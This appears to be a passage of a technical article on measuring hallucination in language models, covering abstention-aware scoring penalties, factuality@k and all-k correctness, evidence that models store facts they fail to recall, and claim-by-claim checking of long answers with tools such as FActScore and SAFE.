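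The test used 200 responses to TriviaQA questions from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with and without reasoning before the answer. Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but 66% of its responses were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). If every confabulation counts as an error, reasoning raised accuracy but lowered the net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The net score was at most −49 with reasoning and at least −25 without it, since at most 28% of the responses without reasoning were wrong.

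That reversal depends only on counting refusals separately, not on the clinical categories. The evidence for those categories is weaker because it comes from one very small model. It is also unclear how well the clinical terms fit, since every TriviaQA answer responds to a direct question. "Spontaneous" must then describe how confident and elaborate an answer is, rather than whether anyone asked for it.

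### Why accuracy rewards guessing

As the birthday example showed, accuracy rewards even a blind guess over an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues think this is partly why models hallucinate. In the 2025 version of their paper, they compare models to students who bluff in exams. They imagine a Model A that admits when it is unsure and a Model B that is the same except that it always guesses. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and one in ten of B's guesses is right. Model A scores 60% and Model B scores 64%, so B ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers.

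A journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It proves that under this kind of scoring, some answer always has a better expected score than an abstention, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being correct.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Its graders score responses to real user requests out of ten. A response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough while most of the tests that developers care about reward guessing.

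Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined 2.6%. OpenAI's newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. The accuracy of o4-mini was less than five points higher, but it made more than three times as many errors.

When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary prompt was therefore due to caution rather than to knowing less. Its error rate also rose to 76.7%.

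### Penalties and the break-even rule

The standard remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

q − L(1 − q)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, when the probability of being correct, q, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If t is this threshold, then L = t / (1 − t), so a tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75% confident should set the penalty to 0.75 / 0.25, or 3.

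| Penalty for an error | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A tester can create the same incentives by giving credit for abstentions. If a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering still raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because they find it easier to understand.

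The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. The penalty reflects a judgment about how bad errors are, and changing it can change the ranking. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 36 = 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat it if its accuracy were above about 49%, even though it trails with a penalty of 1. On the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini with any penalty above about 0.08.

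No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt states how errors and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that abstains at 70% confidence loses points on the test, but has arguably followed the instruction.

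To test the effect on developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple method for reducing hallucination to four models in February 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent and abstained otherwise. The results below are for prompts with no scoring rule, and the error figures are calculated from the published scores.

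| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors per question before | Errors per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method cut errors for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the method improved the average score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstaining has no benefit at a penalty of 0, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The other penalties are therefore a fairer test of the original method.

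Without the method, the models were also overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

### From classification errors to invented facts

Scoring can explain why a model keeps guessing, but not why it produces falsehoods in the first place. To explain that, Kalai and colleagues look at pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They show that a model can learn to generate errors even if everything in the collection is true.

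Their argument compares generating text with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Take all plausible texts of some kind and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A test for this task draws half its examples from the true training distribution and half at random from the errors, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can act as the classifier: it labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The main theorem is then

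generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The theorem follows from looking at the two ways in which the classifier can go wrong:

- It may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It may reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. If the model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution, something has to fill that share of its output. Valid texts can fill only a little of it when they are few, and errors make up the rest.

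The term δ measures how far the model departs from the assumption in the second case. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier were wrong on 20% of the test, the model's generative error rate would be at least 39.5% minus δ.

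A second theorem connects hallucination to rare facts. It builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a bound for a setting without prompts or abstentions. Both results use Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once estimates how likely the next thing is to be new. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of such facts.

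The bound is approximate because the theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows. With a million examples, the term is about 12 percentage points, so a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%, before subtracting δ. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%.

Rarity does not explain all hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues note that papers and books usually get several mentions online, yet models have often invented references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Other errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because models process text in tokens instead of letters.

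### Objections and the cost of refusing

The theorems in the 2023 paper apply only to models that still match their training distribution, as measured by δ, although its title suggests that hallucination is inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates and has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim of inevitability, since later training can teach a model to abstain. The bounds explain where errors come from but set no minimum hallucination rate for a finished product.

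Kalai and colleagues argue that even better models and search will not make the problem go away by raising accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. That seems right, although such questions may be a small part of ordinary use.

Their claim that accuracy scores cause hallucination to persist is harder to test. The experiment with four models shows that scoring by accuracy makes a useful method look bad, but it doesn't show that any developer has dropped such a method for that reason. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini, which declines to answer far more often than o4-mini and has lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers evidently do not always follow the incentive to maximize accuracy.

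The most practical objection is that penalties can encourage needless refusal. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. They considered this case rare because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Six months later, MiniCPM5-1B came close to declining them all.

Asking a model to guess where it had declined, then grading the guesses, gives an estimate of how many refusals were needless. When the prompt asked for its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the withheld answers were right, so declining was the better choice at almost any penalty for errors. With Gemini 3 Pro, roughly a third of the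 answers that the consistency method suppressed were correct. Suppression is still worthwhile at a penalty of 1, but a user who can easily check an answer might prefer to see it.

Open rubrics have a drawback, which Kalai and colleagues concede: people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still bluff in ordinary conversation, so testers also need results from prompts without a scoring rule. The three labels of correct, incorrect and abstained also don't cover a reply such as "I would guess 1998", which gives the user both an answer and a warning.

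## Asking each question several times: factuality@k

The scores so far rest on one answer per question. A wrong answer might come from a model that never gets that question right or from one that usually does. Averaging over many questions does not separate these cases. Suppose model X is always right on half of a question set and never right on the rest, while model Y has a 50% chance of being right on every question. Both have an accuracy of 50%. If a tester asks each question four times, X is right at least once on 50% of the questions, and right all four times on those same questions. Y is right at least once on 94% of the questions and all four times on 6%.

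### Scoring k answers

Factuality@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. It applies pass@k, a score from tests of computer code, to facts. The name is not standard, and papers on factual recall such as *Thinking to Recall* (2026) use the term pass@k. All-k correctness, often written pass^k, is the chance that all k answers are correct. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses F1@K, which scores one long answer. This score combines the share of the answer's claims that are supported with its progress towards K supported claims, so K is a number of claims rather than samples.

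To estimate these chances, a tester draws n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The formulas then consider every possible set of k answers among the n:

factuality@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k correctness = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. C(n − c, k) counts the sets with no correct answers, and C(c, k) counts the sets with only correct answers. With n = 8 and k = 4, there are 70 sets in total.

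| Correct answers out of 8 | Single answer | At least one of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75% | 100% | 21% |
| 2 | 25% | 79% | 0% |

With six correct answers, 15 of the 70 sets are entirely correct, and no set can be entirely wrong because there are only two wrong answers. With two correct answers, 15 sets are entirely wrong and none is entirely correct.

Raising the share of correct answers to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average, because it treats a share measured on eight answers as exact. For the question with six correct answers, this shortcut would put all-4 correctness at 0.75⁴, or 32%. The formulas above are right on average, but their estimate for a single question is still rough. A model that is right 75% of the time would fail four times in a row about once in 256 attempts, so an estimate of "100%" doesn't mean that success is certain. The estimates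 become useful when a tester averages them over many questions.

Factuality@k also doesn't distinguish incorrect answers from abstentions. If a model gives two correct answers out of eight, factuality@4 is 79% whether the other six are incorrect or abstentions. The same formula can be applied to incorrect answers. If i of n answers are incorrect, the chance that at least one of k answers is incorrect is 1 − C(n − i, k) / C(n, k). In the example, that is 100% if the other six are incorrect and 0% if they are abstentions. A test of confabulation should therefore report this figure too.

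Even very strong models can show a wide gap between the two scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four related tasks, and the any-of-four and all-of-four scores are calculated by family. The top five models got 96–98% of prompts right on a single try. All five scored 100% on any-of-four but averaged 85.8% on all-of-four.

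Most of that drop is expected, since a model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, independently, gets four in a row right 89% of the time. The test's makers also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, which selects for failure. These figures are a poor measure of factual accuracy, because 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

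### Choosing k, n and the temperature

The right measure and the right k depend on how people will use the answers. Factuality@k suits cases where someone can check several answers and keep a correct one. All-k correctness suits an automated system that asks the same question repeatedly and acts on every reply. Use with k = 1 is appropriate when a user asks once and cannot check the answer.

A large k rewards lucky guesses when few answers are plausible. If a model picks blindly among m equally likely answers, its factuality@k is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k:

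| Plausible answers | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 32 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 (a month) | 8% | 29% | 94% | 100% |
| 365 (a birthday) | 0.3% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

At k = 256, a model that guesses birthdays at random would still get about half of them right at least once. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing questions with many plausible answers, or by reporting the score that guessing would get.

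Grading mistakes accumulate as well. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. If its mistakes were independent, a model that gave 256 wrong answers would have a 92% chance of getting credit for at least one. The real figure would be lower, because models repeat the same wrong answers and a grader will tend to grade the repeats the same way. All-k correctness falls when the grader rejects correct answers. SimpleQA's grader rejected about 1.6% of a human annotator's correct answers, and at that rate a perfect model would score about 94% on all-4 correctness.

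If none of n sampled answers is correct, the model's true rate of correct answers could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is 31% for 8 samples, 9% for 32, 2.3% for 128 and 0.3% for 1,000. Eight samples are far too few to show that a model cannot produce a fact.

They can be enough for an average, though. Calderon and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data to see how much the share of facts a model usually got right would vary with n. At n = 8, the middle 90% of results fell within a range of one percentage point. This range reflects only random variation in the answers, and a different set of facts could change the result much more.

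Temperature matters because at zero every sample is the same and repetition adds nothing. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and one wrong answer 90%. The chance that 32 samples will all be wrong is then 3%. At T = 0.5, the probability of the right answer falls to 1.2%, and the chance of 32 wrong samples rises to 68%.

This directly affects attempts to sort facts by how well a model knows them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, drew 32 answers to each question at T = 0.5, with four worked examples in the prompt, and used these categories:

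| Category | Share of answers correct | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 85% or more | 28–32 |
| Maybe known | 30% to under 85% | 10–27 |
| Weakly known | Above 0% but under 30% | 1–9 |
| Unknown | 0% | 0 |

The fact in the example above would count as unknown about two times in three, but at T = 1 it would usually count as weakly known. Even so, the categories match differences in how a model responds to contradictory text. When Zhou and colleagues showed a model a passage with an altered answer, it followed the passage more than 70% of the time on unknown and weakly known facts, even when the alteration was extreme. On highly known facts, it soon rejected the passage as the alterations became more extreme. Still, "unknown" here means only that the model did not produce the answer in 32 attempts at one temperature.

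### Stored facts that a model does not recall

Calderon and colleagues use a question set called WikiProfile to tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it. The set has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts. One fact is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the questions about this fact supply the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name. Another four omit the text. Two of these ask for the bassist, and two "reverse" questions ask for the band. The last four repeat those four as multiple-choice questions.

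Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web search to look for alternative answers. If any question about a fact was ambiguous, the pipeline dropped the fact. The researchers then examined 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question and removed 43 of them.

The study tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI with and without reasoning before the answer. With eight answers to each question, it collected about 4.5 million responses. The grade for a question is c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i is the number of incorrect ones. Abstentions and partly correct answers are left out. A model that declined seven times and was right once would get full marks, but these excluded responses made up less than 5% of the total.

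As before, a fact is encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on either question with text, and known if it is above 0.5 on all four without. Models always answered the questions with text without reasoning first. Combining the results gives a profile of each model:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not known, even with reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Known without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
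| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model did not encode but answered correctly after reasoning. The two middle columns together give the share of facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly, which is 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. The paper gives this range as 25–33% in one place and 26–34% in another. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58% of these facts and GPT-5 recovered 64%.

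Among Google's open Gemma models, larger size mostly reduced the share of facts that were not encoded, from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that a model had encoded but could not recall even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of five points. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% from unpopular ones, a gap of 21 points. Reasoning cut this gap to 12.5 points. In the largest models, the decline in recall for rare topics, which Smith and colleagues measured with scholarly references, may therefore come more from failing to retrieve facts than from failing to store them.

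Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. A model can pass a multiple-choice question by ruling out wrong options, so this is weaker evidence of a stored fact than an unaided answer. But it suggests that models often store the link between a band and its bassist in both directions, even when they cannot name the band unaided.

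Rewording made little difference overall, with no significant effect in 104 statistical comparisons of formal and conversational phrasings. Wording could still matter for a particular fact, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

### More varied answers or better recall

Reasoning could raise scores merely by making answers more varied, so that one of eight is more likely to be right. To test this, Calderon and colleagues used a curve called correct≥p, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least a fraction p of the time. For a question with c correct answers out of n, they take c/n as the chance of a correct answer. They then work out the probability of at least m correct answers in another n attempts, where m is pn rounded up:

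P(K ≥ m) = Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ C(n, j) (c/n)ʲ (1 − c/n)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The question counts towards correct≥p if this probability is above 50%. If six of the eight answers are correct, the probability is 68% for p = 0.75 and 37% for p = 0.875, so the question counts at 0.75 but not at 0.875.

The calculation is unnecessary. The imagined rerun has the same number of attempts as the original, so counting the questions with at least m correct answers always gives the same result. The curve therefore starts at the share of questions answered correctly at least once in eight attempts and ends at the share answered correctly all eight times.

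Reasoning raised the start of the curve for every model in this analysis. For most models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it also raised the end. More varied answers cannot explain the higher end, because variety makes a run of correct answers less likely. The Gemma models were not trained to reason and did so only because the prompt told them to. Reasoning raised the start of the curve and lowered the end for all of them except the smallest, which the analysis left out. Reporting only factuality@k or only all-k correctness would therefore miss part of the effect, since the same change can improve the first and harm the second.

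### Can the context give the answer away?

The claim that leading models encode 95–98% of the facts depends on the Wikipedia text not revealing the answer. Otherwise, a model might work out what fits the gap instead of recalling it. Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off for these questions and told the question-writing model to reject answers that were easy to guess, such as "South Africa" when the text has just said that an airline is based in Johannesburg.

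These precautions leave some room for inference. A model can make a simple deduction without writing it out. The instructions also give the fungus that causes Panama disease, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*, as an example of an excellent choice, although the text before it mentions "Fusarium wilt".

A direct test would use passages about events too recent for the training data. If a model filled those gaps correctly, it would have to be inferring the answers. Calderon and colleagues report no such control, but Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, ran a similar test on OLMo 2, a model family whose training data is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about events after the models' release and kept only those that no model could answer without the options. The 7-billion-parameter model got 33–34% right and the 32-billion-parameter model got 44%. Neither had seen the answers,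 so the larger model was apparently better at working them out. Guessing from a list is easier than filling a gap, so these percentages don't apply to WikiProfile, but the trend suggests that part of the rise in "encoding" with model size is better inference.

GPT-5 failed to encode 4% of the facts, and without reasoning it could not recall another 34%. Even if every inferred answer belonged to that 34%, inference would have to account for about 15% of all facts before missing facts were as common as recall failures. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on only 14% of facts and must have stored some of those, so probably fewer than 15% of facts are easy to guess, though a larger model can make harder guesses. The finding that direct recall is GPT-5's main problem therefore looks fairly safe. With reasoning turned on, however, recall failures fall to 12% of facts, and inference on about 4%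 would be enough to make the two kinds of failure equally common.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) searched for stored facts in the model's internal activations instead of adding context to the prompt. They tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The roughly 1,700 questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question at T = 1 and added the reference answer if it had not come up.

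The researchers measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer on the list with every incorrect one and finding the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. Some scores used only the probabilities the model assigned to its output. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. On average, measured knowledge was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

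One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On about a sixth of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. The 9% fell to 7.2% when the definition also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

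The score also depended heavily on k and temperature. A single answer at T = 1 was correct for 13% of questions, a greedy answer for 21%, and at least one of the 1,000 samples for 44%. Gekhman and colleagues caution that some of the 44% may reflect guessing. Picking the sample that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

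The probe might have learned in part to prefer plausible names, whether or not they were correct, which would help a real name on a list of odd ones. Its examples of right answers came from greedy decoding, while its wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which tends to produce stranger text. One way to check would be to add real but wrong names that the model had also never produced.

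Ye and colleagues tested a different probe and found some evidence that it relies on more than plausibility. On rare facts from OLMo 2's training data, the probe scored 84% at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own answers were correct only 54% of the time. On events after the models' release, with no worked examples in the prompt, the probe's score fell to 51–64%. A probe that relied only on plausibility should have done about as well on the new events as on the old facts.

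### Training a model to recall what it already has

If a model can produce some right answers but rarely does, training might make them more likely without teaching it any new facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026) on versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answered each training question five times without reasoning, and the training made answers more likely if a grader accepted them and less likely if it did not. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions.

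Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models raised accuracy only slightly, because this method cannot help when the most common answer is wrong.

They then compared pass@k before and after training for values of k from 1 to 256. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two answers as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed substantially as k approached 256. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly took answers the model already produced occasionally and made them its most likely ones. That is reasonable, but the narrowing gap is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because lucky guesses and grading mistakes also help the original models most at large k.

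Their analysis of individual questions avoids this problem because it grades the trained model on a single greedy answer. They took the Natural Questions items that the original model got wrong under greedy decoding and counted its correct answers in 128 samples. Training fixed about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. Some of the facts behind that 6–13% were probably just rare in the original model's output, since a model that is right 1% of the time will get all 128 samples wrong in 28% of cases.

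Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples were surprisingly useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced, on average, 83% of the gain from training on all of it. The model occasionally got one right during training, and the reward then made that answer more likely.

Part of the measured improvement may come from the grader. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. People accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a gain of eight. The grader accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. It accepted none of the answers that people rejected, so it was too strict. The samples are small, but they suggest that training also taught the models to phrase answers in ways the grader recognised.

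Training did not help on SimpleQA, where the models scored about 4–5% before and after. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of correct answers to reward. One would also expect this result if these fairly small models had never stored most of the facts.

### Missing or inaccessible?

WikiProfile, *Inside-Out* and *Beyond Reasoning* use different methods, but all suggest that models store some facts they rarely or never produce. The share of errors this explains seems to depend heavily on the model and the facts. On Wikipedia facts, failures of direct recall far outnumber missing facts for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the reverse is true for Gemma 3 1B.

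The small models in the other two studies fall in between. The probe found the right answer for about a sixth of the questions that had no correct answer in 1,000 samples, and reinforcement learning fixed 6–13% of the failed questions that had none in 128. If these successes reflect stored facts, the figures are lower limits, because a better probe or longer training might recover more. But most of the failures remain unexplained, and the models may well lack many of those facts.

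A tester who gets no correct answers to a question should therefore report the number of samples, the temperature, and the upper limit these place on how often the model could be right. The evidence isn't enough to call the fact "unknown" to the model, and for a large model and a well-documented fact that label is probably wrong.

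## Checking the claims in a long answer against outside sources

Most chatbot answers are longer than the name or date that answers a closed-book question. A one-page biography might make thirty true statements and three false ones, and a single "correct" or "incorrect" label would lose most of that information. Researchers therefore split long answers into separate claims and check each one against an outside source.

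### The procedure on a short biography

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Elena Marsh was a British botanist who was born in Leeds in 1931. She found a new species of fern in Peru in 1962 and later directed the Halden Botanic Garden. Her lectures inspired everyone who heard them." Suppose also that the best source, an obituary, confirms the first sentence and that she found the fern in 1962, but places the discovery in Ecuador and does not mention the garden.

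| Step | Result for the biography | An error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | Five claims, about her profession, her birth, the fern, the garden and the lectures | The fern claim combines a discovery, a place and a year, so one wrong detail spoils all three |
| Make each claim understandable alone | "She later directed the garden" becomes "Elena Marsh later directed the Halden Botanic Garden" | The software puts in the wrong name |
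| Drop claims that nobody can check | The claim about the lectures goes | The software keeps an opinion or drops a real claim |
| Retrieve evidence | A search finds the obituary | The search finds a novelist with the same name |
| Label each claim | Profession and birth are supported, the fern is contradicted and the garden is undecided | The judging model overlooks "Ecuador" and accepts the fern claim |
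| Aggregate | Two of four claims are supported, or 50% | A reader takes the other 50% to be false, although the garden claim may be true |

Other reasonable choices would change the score substantially. If the software splits the fern claim into a discovery, a place and a year, four of six claims are supported, or 67%. Also leaving out the undecided claim raises this to four of five, or 80%. With the original split, counting the sentence about the lectures as an unsupported claim gives two of five, or 40%.

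Published systems have to make the same choices, and their instructions aren't always consistent. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts its system used. The splitting prompt calls for a single piece of information per claim, but one of its worked examples keeps "American singer, songwriter, musician, and record producer" together. The prompt for rewriting claims so that they make sense on their own has an example about a book called *The Edge of Something*, but the sample answer replaces "It" with *The Edge of Tomorrow*. A system that made this mistake would look up the wrong book and count any mismatch as an error in the original answer.

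Labelling needs rules for partial and conflicting evidence. VeriScore, a system from 2024, labels a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. It labels a claim as contradicted if some result contradicts a part of it and no result supports that part. All other claims are undecided, including those on which sources disagree and those about something unidentifiable, such as "the approach". One example in its prompt is a claim that Lenny and Carl from *The Simpsons* can hear and are close friends of the Simpson family. This claim is undecided because the search results discuss the pair's friendships but not their hearing.

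### From Wikipedia to web search

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern for most later work. It scores each response by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports, then averages the scores. Its main test used biographies and took Wikipedia as the source, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits counts against the model. The average leaves out responses in which the model declined to answer. The paper acknowledges that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or by writing fewer facts.

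*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are fairly safe for birthplaces and film credits but much less so for medical advice, because a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong publication year.

Jerry Wei and a team at Google DeepMind extended the approach beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They created LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that require long answers, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE splits a response into self-contained claims. For each claim, a language model writes a Google query, then uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it judges whether the results support the claim.

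The DeepMind team compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 claims from the FActScore biographies, and the two agreed on 72%. The team then researched 100 randomly chosen disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76. If those cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any on which it made the same mistake as the annotators. The comparison somewhat favours SAFE, because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE and the team could search the whole web.

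SAFE does less well on technical material. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduates label roughly 120 cited claims from answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with their joint labels 94.0% of the time on whether the cited work was real, but only 81.8% on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. SAFE uses only the short snippets shown in search results, and the relevant detail may be in a table or footnote deep in the paper. It can therefore reject a true claim because the search didn't return the right passage, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

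FActScore and SAFE try to verify everything in a response, which makes little sense for advice, opinions or hypothetical examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instead extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, defines these as descriptions of a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as a time or place. By this definition, the statement that Elena Marsh discovered a fern in Peru in 1962 should probably remain one claim, and the wrong country would make the whole claim wrong.

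People who compared the extracted claims on eight kinds of writing task found VeriScore's more sensible than those of competing methods. Song and colleagues also scored 16 models and found that a model's result on one task, such as biographies, did not necessarily predict its result on another, such as explanations. Testers still use the method with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5 to run VeriScore.

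### F1@K and the reward for length

Precision, the share of claims that are supported, favours short answers. "Elena Marsh was a botanist" would score 100%. A measure of recall would correct for this, but it normally needs a list of everything the answer should contain, and nobody can write a definitive list for an open-ended question. The LongFact team used a number in place of a list. They chose a K, and any answer with at least K supported claims gets full recall. If S claims are supported and N are not, then

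precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Substituting the first two lines into it gives a simpler form:

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K) if S is below K

F1@K = 2S / (2S + N) if S is K or more

Marinescu and colleagues give the example of a model's short biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Wikipedia supported six of its 14 claims, so precision is 6/14, or 0.43. With K = 7, the score is 12 / (14 + 7), or 0.57, because the answer was only one supported claim short of full recall. With K = 14, the score would be 0.43.

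The choice of K can reverse a ranking. The table compares a short answer that has no errors with two long answers that have many. The LongFact team used one of the table's K values, 64.

| Answer | Precision | K = 20 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
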